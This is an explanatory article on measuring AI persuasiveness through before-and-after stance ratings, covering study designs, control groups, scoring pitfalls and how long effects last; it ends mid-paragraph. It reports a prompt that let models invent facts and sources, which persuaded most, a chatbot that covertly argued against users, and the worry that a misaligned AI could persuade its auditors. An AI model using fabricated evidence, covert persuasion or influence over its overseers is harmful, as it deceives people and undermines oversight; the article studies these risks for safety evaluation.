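# Stance shift toward an assigned position as a measure of AI persuasiveness

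## What the measure is and how the basic experiment runs

Stance shift is the change in a person's rated agreement with a claim after they encounter an argument for it. Researchers use it to measure how persuasive a language model is. They give the model one side of a question to argue, called the assigned position. They ask people how much they agree with that position before and after they encounter the argument, and count movement toward it as success. The model, or the human who competes with it, is the persuader, and the person whose agreement the researchers measure is the persuadee.

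In these experiments, "persuasion" covers any influence that moves the rating. Many writers use the word more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses it to mean changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, though accounts differ on the details. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Any of the three could produce the same score.

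### A single trial

Suppose the claim is that emotional AI companions need regulation. A participant first rates the claim on its own, choosing 4 on a scale from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). The participant then reads a short argument for regulation and rates the same claim again. A second rating of 5 gives a stance shift of +1. If the argument puts the participant off and the second rating is 3, the shift is −1. A second rating of 4 gives a shift of 0, which is included in the average.

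Almost every other part of the experiment varies. In much recent work, the participant chats with the persuader in live text instead of reading a fixed passage, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. The persuader can also use voice. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), reported on a study in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

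In every format, the experimenter assigns the position that the persuader argues for. Shifts toward that position count as positive, whether or not the persuader would have taken that side unprompted. Without an assigned position, a model might hedge or present both sides, leaving no direction in which to measure a shift.

### Anthropic's study of April 2024

A clear early example is *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and five colleagues, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published on 9 April 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether newer and larger models persuade better, and how the best of them compared with people.

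The researchers compiled 28 topics, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, for a total of 56. For each claim, three randomly chosen participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words. The researchers assigned the side and the length, let participants choose the style, and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. The study had 3,832 participants in all.

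Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length on the same claims. Two were compact models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and three were larger (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). Because the wording of a request can change how well a model argues, the researchers gave each model four prompts. The first asked for a compelling case that would win over a doubter or an opponent. The second told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and to mix appeals to emotion, logic and credibility. The third asked for convincing logical reasoning. The fourth, which they labelled "Deceptive", allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources.

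Each argument then went to three readers, who rated their stance on the 1 to 7 scale before and after reading it. The researchers averaged the three shifts to score the argument, then averaged the argument scores for each source. A model's overall score is therefore its mean across all four prompts, including the one that allowed it to make things up.

With only three readers per argument, one person who moves two points raises an argument's score by two thirds of a point. Most people in the study moved by one point or not at all, so a single argument's score means little, and comparisons between sources depend on pooling scores across arguments. If each model wrote one argument per claim and prompt, the design gives 1,288 arguments (1,120 from models, 168 from people) and 3,864 pairs of ratings. That fits the data Anthropic released. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models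 and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), which reuses the data to test how well models can predict a reader's second rating, puts the total at 3,939 samples. The control condition presumably accounts for the difference.

That control estimated how much people's ratings drift through inattention or habit, whatever they have just read. The researchers had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C at standard atmospheric pressure. The average shift was close to zero, so people do not change their ratings merely because they have read a paragraph. The control is a weaker baseline for opinion claims, because someone who knows the freezing point of water has a firm reason not to change their rating, while someone with no settled view on space ethics can easily move a point to please the researchers.

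#### What the researchers found

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, did not differ significantly from the human writers, whose arguments still produced the highest average shift. This does not prove that the two were equally persuasive, particularly when most readers barely moved, and Anthropic's phrase "roughly as persuasive as humans" is about the strongest claim the data support. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems moved people further in live text conversation than elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

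Among both the compact and the larger models, each new generation scored higher than the one before. Durmus and colleagues read this as a general trend in which larger and more capable models persuade better. But successive generations differ in training as well as in size, and a comparison of five models cannot separate the two. Later evidence suggests that size matters less than the trend implied. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), an experiment with 25,982 American adults, suggested that the persuasiveness of fixed messages would soon stop rising with model size. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two versions of one model, equal in scale and released seven months apart, that differed in post-training, the tuning that follows initial training. They differed in persuasiveness by more than the institute's statistical models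 would predict from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training.

Of the four prompts, the Deceptive prompt persuaded most overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than emotional and rhetorical language, and evidence worked even when it was inaccurate. Durmus and colleagues suggested that readers may sometimes accept what they read without verifying it. Each model's headline score averaged its results across all four prompts, so a quarter of the weight came from arguments in which the model was allowed to make things up. The human writers received no instructions about accuracy.

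#### The limits the researchers stated

Several of the limits that Anthropic listed concern its comparison of models with human writers. The human writers had no particular expertise in persuasion, and Anthropic did not test model drafts edited by people, which might have been more persuasive than the work of either alone. Each argument was a single passage that readers could not question or reply to. The study was conducted in English, on topics that mattered mainly in the United States.

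Two other limits could bias the measured shift in opposite directions. Readers who remember their first rating may stay near it, an anchoring effect that would shrink the shift. Readers who guess what result the researchers want may report more movement than they feel, which would inflate it. The design provides no way to estimate the size of either effect. The researchers also conceded that persuasion is subjective and that self-reported numbers may miss much of how differently people respond to the same text.

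The researchers measured nothing after the second rating, so they did not find out whether the new opinions lasted or whether anyone acted on them. They thought action unlikely after one short argument on a subject that few people fight about. They also warned that laboratory results might not carry over to ordinary life, where experience, friends and trusted sources shape opinions. A later field experiment supports that warning. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation most resembled a laboratory trial, because the experimenter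 scheduled the argument.

Durmus and colleagues also tried replacing human readers with models that rated claims before and after an argument. The models' scores correlated poorly with human judgements. The researchers suspected that models are biased towards their own writing, or change their ratings too readily in response to any argument.

### Why the claims were matters of opinion

The 2024 topics were new enough that few people had firm views on them. Anthropic chose them because it hypothesised that opinions on them would be easier to change, whereas long public argument tends to entrench opinion. Earlier studies of AI-written arguments had used more divisive subjects, such as assault weapons. Using newer topics makes an effect easier to detect but harder to generalise. Axios pointed out at the time, in *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans*, that in an election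 year this left open what chatbots could do in the most contentious debates.

Opinion claims have no ground truth, or agreed correct answer, so a researcher cannot mark a persuadee's final belief right or wrong. This is possible for a fact such as the freezing point of water, and an argument that talks people out of that fact has misled them. A person's view on regulating AI companions depends partly on facts, such as whether these products make people withdraw from others, and partly on how much protection the person thinks adults should have from their own choices. Two people who know the same facts can reasonably give final ratings of 2 and 6.

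Scoring depends only on how far readers move toward the assigned position. Since each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, one argument earned points for moving its readers toward regulation while another earned points for moving its readers away. Even if one side has the better case, movement toward the other side counts equally. This is an advantage for a pure measure of influence, because a persuader cannot score well simply by having the truth on its side. It also means that a high score does not show whether the persuadees' opinions improved.

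### Who uses the scores and why

Election researchers want to know whether chatbots could sway voters more than existing campaign methods do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

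Anthropic studied AI persuasiveness partly because of concerns about misuse, including disinformation and attempts to talk people into acting against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI system whose goals differ from those of its makers could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

Some laboratories use the measure in safety checks on new models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model would reach if it could substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add to the risk of severe harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that the company's researchers simulate misuse by explicitly prompting a model to manipulate people. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*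 (2025), 610 participants gave a numerical opinion before and after the experiment. Some talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them of a specified position and could use manipulative techniques, while the others read flashcards of common arguments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, meaning that the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high with the model as with the non-AI baseline. This matched the previous model's result and was below the company's alert threshold.

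Other developers do not use stance shift in this way. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a game in which Grok tries to make another model say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself. Grok won 8 percent of the games, and xAI concluded that Grok posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The game involves no human participants and no opinions, so its result is weak evidence of how far Grok would move a person's rating. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people (Fortune, 2025). It now handles that risk outside its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests for severe harms, by limiting political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

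## How two ratings become a persuasiveness score

A before-and-after trial yields two ratings for each persuadee. To turn them into a score for the persuader, researchers mark each change as toward or away from the assigned position, average the changes, and subtract the movement they would expect without any persuasion. Each step can be done in more than one defensible way, and the choice can give quite different scores for the same conversations.

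### The signed shift

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, used GPT-5 to argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers scored each one with a simple formula:

signed shift = (rating after − rating before) × s

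The multiplier s is +1 if the persuader argues for the claim and −1 if it argues against it. Suppose a persuadee's rating falls from 70 to 55. The signed shift is −15 × −1 = +15 if the persuader argued against the claim, and −15 if it argued for the claim. Without the multiplier, successes on opposite sides of a question would cancel out when researchers averaged them.

### Subtracting the control group

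Because ratings drift even when nobody argues, researchers assign some participants at random to a control condition and subtract its drift:

persuasive effect = mean signed shift with the persuader − mean signed shift in the control condition

The control group's drift has to be measured toward the side the persuader argued, then subtracted from the shift in the persuaded group. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations and 616 participants, opinions ran from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), and the control group drifted 0.22 points toward "not far enough". Ratings moved 1.13 points toward "not far enough" when the assistant argued that side, and 0.18 points toward "too far" when it argued the other. Without a correction, the assistant looks six times as persuasive when arguing "not far enough". Because the drift was toward "not far enough", correcting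 for it lowers the 1.13 to 0.91 and raises the 0.18 to 0.40, a ratio of a little over two to one.

Some studies compare final ratings instead of shifts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, define the persuasive effect as the treatment group's mean final opinion minus the control group's. Random assignment gives the two groups the same average starting point, apart from chance, so both methods estimate the same quantity.

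Chance can still make the groups' first ratings differ in any one study, which is one reason analysts adjust for the first rating. Suppose the treated group starts at 52 and finishes at 60, while the control group starts at 49 and finishes at 50. The final ratings differ by 10 points and the shifts by 7. People who start higher tend to finish higher, but usually by less than the full starting difference, so the best estimate lies between 7 and 10. A regression estimates the slope b, the average difference in final ratings for each one-point difference in first ratings. The adjusted effect is then 10 − 3b, or 7.3 points if b is 0.9. The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, because most of the variation in people's final ratings existed before anyone tried to persuade them.

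The usual version of this adjustment assumes that the slope is the same in every group. That assumption failed in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which compared texts from models at different stages of training, because the effect of a text depended on the reader's initial attitude. A single adjusted average then describes the effect better for some initial attitudes than for others, so the study also needed an analysis that let the effect vary with initial attitude.

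### What each control subtracts

The simplest control group receives no message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field's methods, cites a propaganda experiment in which about 24 percent of people agreed with an article's thesis without reading the article, compared with 47 percent of those who read a human-written version. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes the agreement that already existed. The remaining 23 points include every effect of reading the article, including the effect of spending time on the subject.

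Reading or chatting can change a rating regardless of the content, so many researchers give the control group something neutral to do. *Successive Training Stages* used a neutral text. Readers of GPT-4's persuasive text shifted by 0.055 on the study's measure, about the same as the 0.056 shift among readers of the neutral text. A model fine-tuned for persuasion produced a shift of 0.178, or about 0.12 after subtracting the neutral text's shift.

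The equivalent in conversation studies is a chat about an unrelated topic. Moore and colleagues had control participants discuss topics such as whether dogs are better than cats, then asked them again about the original claim. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether AI dialogues reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and drew the control topic at random from three so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary topic. Subtracting the shift after an unrelated chat removes the effect of talking to a machine for ten minutes, but not the effect of thinking about the issue.

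That second effect can be large. *The AI's Poker Face* included a non-directive assistant, which had no side to argue, and opinions in that group still moved 0.54 points toward "not far enough". With this group as the baseline, the assistant arguing "not far enough" has an effect of 0.59 and the one arguing "too far" has an effect of 0.72, which reverses their order. The gap between them is well within chance, but the choice of control alone caused this large change in the comparison.

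A stricter control gives people the arguments without the conversation, as Google DeepMind's flashcards do by presenting the assigned side's case on static cards. Subtracting this group's shift removes the effect of the arguments alone and leaves what the live exchange adds. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of 41 percent. Those figures imply an effect of roughly 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. The contrast was wider in the study by Costello and colleagues, where the dialogue reduced belief by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did, but by only about 3 points more than a single message tailored to the participant. Someone who saw only the 3-point effect, without knowing the control, might conclude that the AI had barely persuaded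 anyone.

Some studies compare the AI only with a human persuader. This comparison shows which moved people further, but not whether either moved them at all.

### Asking twice or asking once

Some experiments skip the first rating. Researchers ask for opinions only at the end and compare the groups. Political scientists long preferred this after-only design because they feared that people asked twice would anchor on their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that asking twice gave much the same results with far less statistical noise.

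A larger test gave partly different results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six classic survey experiments with 13,163 American adults and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. Asking twice shrank the measured effects by 20 percent on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 29 percent. It also roughly halved the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision. An after-only study would need about four times as many people to achieve the same reduction. Separating the two ratings with more questions did not prevent the shrinkage.

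These two figures give a rough idea of when asking twice is more accurate than asking only afterward. Suppose the true effect is E, and an after-only study gives an unbiased estimate with standard error S. Its expected squared error is S². The before-and-after estimate has a bias of 0.2E and a standard error of 0.5S, so its expected squared error is 0.04E² + 0.25S². That is smaller than S² as long as E is less than about 4.3 times S. Asking twice is therefore more accurate in small and medium-sized studies, but in very large ones it may understate the effect for little benefit. If every persuader's score shrinks by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. However, none of the six experiments involved a chatbot, so the shrinkage in AI conversations could be larger or smaller than a fifth.

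### Choosing the side after the first answer

Researchers also decide how to assign the position. In their 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues fixed ten policy stances in advance and had persuaders argue for them whatever the persuadee thought, so some persuadees already agreed. Moore and colleagues instead had GPT-5 argue against each person's first answer, supporting the claim if the rating was 50 or below and opposing it otherwise. This rule gives every persuadee at least 50 points of room to move, and the score reflects winning people over rather than strengthening the views of people who already agree.

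The rule also produces a positive score when the conversation has no effect. Suppose everyone's settled view is 50, but on any given day half happen to answer 55 and half 45. The persuader argues against the claim with the people at 55 and for it with the people at 45. Even if the conversation changes nobody's mind, both groups will average 50 on the next rating. Each group has then moved 5 points in the persuader's direction, so the persuader scores +5. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

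The size of the false shift depends on how steady people's answers are. Let m be the average rating, and r the correlation between people's first and second ratings when nobody persuades them. If the ratings are equally spread out both times, people who first answer x will answer m + r(x − m) on average the second time. When the rule divides people at m, the expected false shift is (1 − r) times the distance between x and m. For example, if the correlation is 0.9 and first answers are typically 25 points from the average, the expected false shift is 2.5 points.

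The control group removes this error only if researchers score it by the same rule. They must score a control participant who first answers 55 as if the persuader had argued for a lower rating, and one who first answers 45 as if it had argued for a higher one. The control group then also scores +5, and subtracting this from the treatment group's +5 leaves zero. If researchers use the raw change in the control group instead, the falls and rises cancel, the control group scores zero, and all 5 points of error remain in the persuasive effect. Moore and colleagues assigned a side to every participant, including those in the control group.

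When the position is fixed, the false rises and falls also cancel among the persuadees, provided the sample covers the whole scale. They don't cancel when researchers recruit from one end. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their chosen conspiracy theory at 50 or above, so some decline was likely even without persuasion. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat, so ordinary drift, including regression to the mean, explains about a tenth of the raw change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) faced the same risk, because its chatbot argued for leniency with 47 people who had all rated behaviour as more immoral than the scale's midpoint. Their average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, in the direction that regression alone would produce. The effect held when the study compared each direction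 of persuasion separately with the control group and when it ran a further check for regression.

### Different movements behind the same average

Even a well-controlled average gives little information about which people changed their stance. Suppose two persuaders each try to convince five people of a claim, and the control group's ratings shift 2 points toward agreement.

| | Persuader A | Persuader B |
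|---|---|---|
| Ratings before | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| Ratings after | 38, 38, 38, 38, 38 | 80, 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| Mean shift | 8 | 8 |
| Persuasive effect | 6 | 6 |
| People who changed sides | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Persuader A has softened everyone's opposition but would win no votes in a referendum held that day. Persuader B has converted one of the five people and left the other four's views unchanged. A campaign would prefer B, while someone concerned about slow changes in a whole population's opinions might worry more about A.

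Real conversations can resemble B's. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 persuadees into two groups by how their ratings moved during the dialogue, 44 people ended about 4 points from where they began and 40 ended about 44 points away. The overall mean is about 23 points, which is typical of neither group. The amount of movement varied widely, but the two groups may be halves of a continuous range rather than two kinds of people, because the sorting method always produces as many groups as researchers request.

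Counting the people who change sides avoids this difficulty, but the count depends heavily on where people start. If Persuader A's five people had begun at 45 instead of 30, the same 8-point shift would have moved all of them across the midpoint. The count also needs a control group, since a few people cross the midpoint even when no one tries to persuade them. Among initial opponents in the 2026 contest, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting the stance, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

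An intervention may change one measure and not the other. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people decided whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended, then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts. Giving the assistant a warm tone, or having it explain things in terms of the participant's work and hobbies, changed how far people's confidence shifted, but neither detectably changed how many reversed their decision. All four groups talked with such an assistant, so the experiment can compare styles but cannot show how many people would have reversed their decision without one.

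#### Room to move and movement in opposite directions

The ends of the scale limit how far a persuader can move someone. Someone who already rates a claim at 95 can move only 5 points toward it, however good the argument. In the 2026 contest, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a lack of room may explain part of the difference. *The AI's Poker Face* shows a similar pattern. The assistant arguing "not far enough" had an estimated effect of 0.96 points on a person at the midpoint, about 1.5 on someone two points toward "too far", and about 0.5 on someone two points toward "not far enough". Few people in the last group were likely to be at the end of the scale, so some of the pattern may arise because people who already agree have less reason to move. Under either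 explanation, a persuader who happens to argue for popular claims will score lower.

Large movements in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a message moves half its readers up by 10 points and half down by 10, the mean shift is zero. One experiment that Jordan and colleagues repeated was designed to push the two parties' supporters apart, by telling people that Democrats tend to favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and that Republicans tend to oppose it. The researchers therefore measured the gap between the parties instead of the overall mean. They also compared the spread of individual changes in the treated and control groups, and found that the treatment increased it most among strong partisans. Persuasion studies could report this spread too, since they already have both ratings for every person.

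#### Odds ratios

Some developers, including Google DeepMind, summarise side changes or belief changes with an odds ratio. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who change divided by the number who do not. Among participants in *Just the Facts* who began above the midpoint, 75 of 324 ended below it after the dialogue, compared with 3 of 197 in the control group. The odds were therefore 0.30 (75/249) in the dialogue group and 0.015 (3/194) in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of about 19.

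That odds ratio sounds more dramatic than the equivalent difference of 22 percentage points, and it is much less stable. If one more person in the control group had changed sides, the ratio would have been about 15, and with one fewer, about 29, while the percentage-point difference would hardly have changed. The increase that an odds ratio represents also depends on the baseline. A ratio of 3.6 raises a 10 percent chance of change to 29 percent, and a 40 percent chance to 71 percent. Readers need the underlying percentages to tell whether the change was rare or common to begin with.

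### Why scores from different studies rarely compare

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, tried to pool the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. Only seven studies met their criteria. Some recorded opinions on a 5-point scale and others on a 101-point scale, and one recorded whether people complied with the persuader's advice. The outcomes ranged from policy support to ratings of how effective a message seemed.

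Converting ratings from a 1 to 7 scale to a 0 to 100 scale is imprecise, because one step on the first covers about 17 points on the second. A person whose opinion moves 8 points may give the same answer twice on the coarser scale, while another whose opinion moves 2 points may cross a boundary and register a full step.

The usual remedy is to divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. Hölbling and colleagues used Hedges' g, a version that corrects for small samples. The result no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on how much the participants disagree. A 6-point effect becomes 0.4 if the standard deviation is 15 and 0.2 if it is 30. The result also depends on which ratings are used to calculate the standard deviation. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 before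 the dialogue, when everyone was in the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 after it. Costello and colleagues divide by the average of the two and report an effect of 0.54. Dividing by the first alone would give 0.70.

Rescaling does not remove differences between studies in the control, the assigned side or the topic. After converting everything to a common unit, Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of this variation disappeared when they accounted for the model, the conversation format and the subject together, although twelve estimates are too few to tell which of these mattered. Comparing persuaders is much safer within a single experiment, where everyone faces the same claims, scale and control.

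### Asking people how persuasive a message seemed

Researchers can instead ask readers to rate how persuasive a message is, without measuring any shift in stance. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) used this method to compare appeals for donations. Readers gave posts written by language models an average persuasiveness rating of 5.09 and posts written by people 4.84. The method costs little, needs no first rating, and works even with readers who already agree. It is also common. *I understand your perspective* (2026) observes that much of the research on AI persuasiveness concerns people's perceptions of it.

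But a reader can admire an argument without accepting it. Noels and colleagues therefore treat perceived persuasiveness as a proxy that may accompany a change of opinion but does not establish one. Hölbling and colleagues add that it may overstate persuasion, because people may give the answer that seems desirable or judge how a message would affect a hypothetical person. In their analysis, they preferred measures of intention or behaviour wherever a study offered them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently change their donations. It therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

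People's perceptions of an AI and its arguments sometimes change in line with its persuasive effect, but this evidently depends on which perception researchers ask about. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to messages of human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and persuadees' ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12. But their ratings of how human it seemed rose by 7.5.

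Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds works no better. Jordan and colleagues asked participants this just after they had given a second rating. Of those whose rating had changed, 39 percent correctly reported the direction of the change, half said their opinion had stayed about the same, and 11 percent said it had moved the opposite way. Some of those who reported no change may have been right about their opinions and just used the scale carelessly.

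## Whether a changed rating is a changed mind

Suppose a persuadee rates the claim that AI companions need regulation at 40, argues with a persuader for ten minutes, and then rates it at 55. The person may have changed their attitude, in which case they would give the same answer to a stranger next month. They may be trying to please the researchers, who arranged for someone to argue for regulation. They may be responding to arguments whose effect will fade within days. They may also be more willing to act, for instance by signing a petition.

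Several of these explanations can be true of one person, and the second rating looks the same in every case. To tell them apart, researchers have to add to the experiment, such as by changing what participants believe the researchers want, asking again after a delay, or offering a chance to act that takes time or money.

### Answers meant to please the researchers

A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from participants guessing what the researchers want. Persuasion experiments seem especially open to it because participants hear one side argued at length and then answer the same question they answered earlier. In many survey experiments, by contrast, participants read one text and never learn that other people read a different one. Subtracting the control group's drift does not remove any demand effect from the score, because the usual control group discusses an unrelated topic,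 such as dogs and cats, and gets no hint about which way their rating of AI regulation is supposed to move.

One way to test for demand effects is to tell some participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected. The measured effects were no larger among participants who knew the hypothesis, as they should have been if participants were trying to help. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

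This is good evidence that demand effects are small in ordinary online surveys. It is weaker evidence about conversations with a persuader, which none of the five designs included. Telling participants the hypothesis in such a conversation would also tell them little they didn't know, because the persuader has already made the wanted answer obvious. If the shift were the same with and without the announcement, it could mean either that nobody was trying to please or that everyone who wanted to please already knew which answer to give.

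A different test, from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), avoids this difficulty by telling some participants that the researchers expect higher answers and others that they expect lower ones. In a persuasion study, persuadees might shift 10 points when told nothing about expectations, 11 when told that the researchers expect them to be persuaded, and 8 when told that the researchers expect them to hold firm. If people's own guesses about what the researchers expect sway them no more than an explicit statement does, the shift without any demand effect lies between 8 and 11.

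Across 11 classic experimental tasks, answers under the two messages differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. Asking participants to do the researchers a favour moved answers several times further. In Kalla's field experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. A demand effect of 0.13 would account for about a third of that. Demand effects would account for more if ten minutes of argument affects people the way a request for a favour does. No one appears to have run the two-way test on an AI persuader.

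Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran a contest between AI and expert humans, argue that effects lasting months are hard to explain as inattention or as participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear (a demand effect). That rules out a demand effect as the explanation for all of AI's effect. But most of AI's effect had disappeared by the follow-up, and some of what disappeared could have been politeness. The argument doesn't help for the human persuaders, because their effect was no longer detectable by then.

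Comparisons within the contest give a better reason to think that demand explains only a minor part of the result. All the persuaders argued for an assigned side, so persuadees could guess the wanted answer whichever persuader they met, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. AI still moved them several points further than the experts did, and its lead over the best-prepared debaters vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. A demand effect that was the same for every persuader would raise all the scores equally, so it could not create those differences. The effect might vary slightly between persuaders, though, because someone who has just lost an argument badly may feel that repeating their first rating would look stubborn.

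### How long the shift lasts

Most experiments take the second rating within minutes of the last argument. Researchers who contact people again later find that much of the shift has disappeared.

In their 2025 experiments on the levers of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on two sets of conversations between participants and GPT-4o about British policy. After one month, 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. In an election study by Lin's team, a chatbot argued for a candidate and moved support by nearly four points out of 100 in the American trials. About a third of the study's initial shift remained weeks later, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

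The longest follow-up comes from the expert-human contest. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all 4,055 persuadees from the three attitude studies to rate their policy stances again, and 2,782 did. Five to ten months had passed, with a median of ten.

| Persuader and subject | Delay | Effect at first | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policy | 1 month | about 10 points | 36 to 42% |
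| Chatbot on election candidates | weeks | nearly 4 points (US) | about a third |
| Several AI models on UK policy | median 10 months | 12.9 points | 14% (1.9 points) |
| Human persuaders on UK policy | median 10 months | 7.3 points | 5% (0.4 points) |

The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some of the effect almost certainly lasted. The interval for the human persuaders, −1.1 to 1.9, includes zero. AI's lead over them shrank from 5.6 points at the start to 1.5.

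The figures in the last column are too imprecise to show that the effects of AI's arguments last better than those of humans' arguments. Dividing the ends of each interval by the first effect gives a retained share of 3 to 26 percent for AI, and from below zero to 26 percent for humans. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that they saw no sign of AI's effects fading faster. They had thought this might happen because long messages arriving within a second leave little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last.

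The follow-up has some weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it (commit to the analysis in advance), and about three in ten persuadees did not return. But return rates were similar after AI and human conversations, and AI's lead held when the researchers adjusted for who was missing.

The results at different delays suggest that part of the shift fades quickly and a smaller part lasts. If an effect kept 40 percent of its size each month, about 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14 percent. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and different people, but most of the persuasive effect measured on the day still seems to be temporary.

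The first answer may have been sincere even though the shift later faded. A person can be convinced in October, forget the reasons by spring, hear the other side from friends, and no longer be convinced in August. This happens with human persuasion too. But given the follow-ups, the 12.9 points can't be read as a lasting change in what people believed.

Changes in some beliefs may last longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and that the reduction persisted two months later (recounted in Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and somebody who learns why one of them is false may remember the reason without remembering the whole conversation. An opinion on housing policy has no equivalent fact to support it. This explanation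 is speculative, since nobody has compared the two kinds of belief using the same persuader and the same delay.

In a later experiment on the same subject, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing in favour raised belief substantially, and a correction afterwards reversed the increase. The reversal is reassuring for anyone worried about misinformation, but it is also what one would expect if some people's ratings follow whichever argument they heard last.

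### What people do afterwards

Much of the concern about persuasive AI is about what people will do, such as how they vote or where they send money. A rating helps assess that concern only if it predicts what people will do.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both ratings and signatures. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. Each participant rated a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs, and the organisation behind it. The treatment group then talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign, while the control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Afterwards everyone could sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. The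 researchers counted only people who completed every step.

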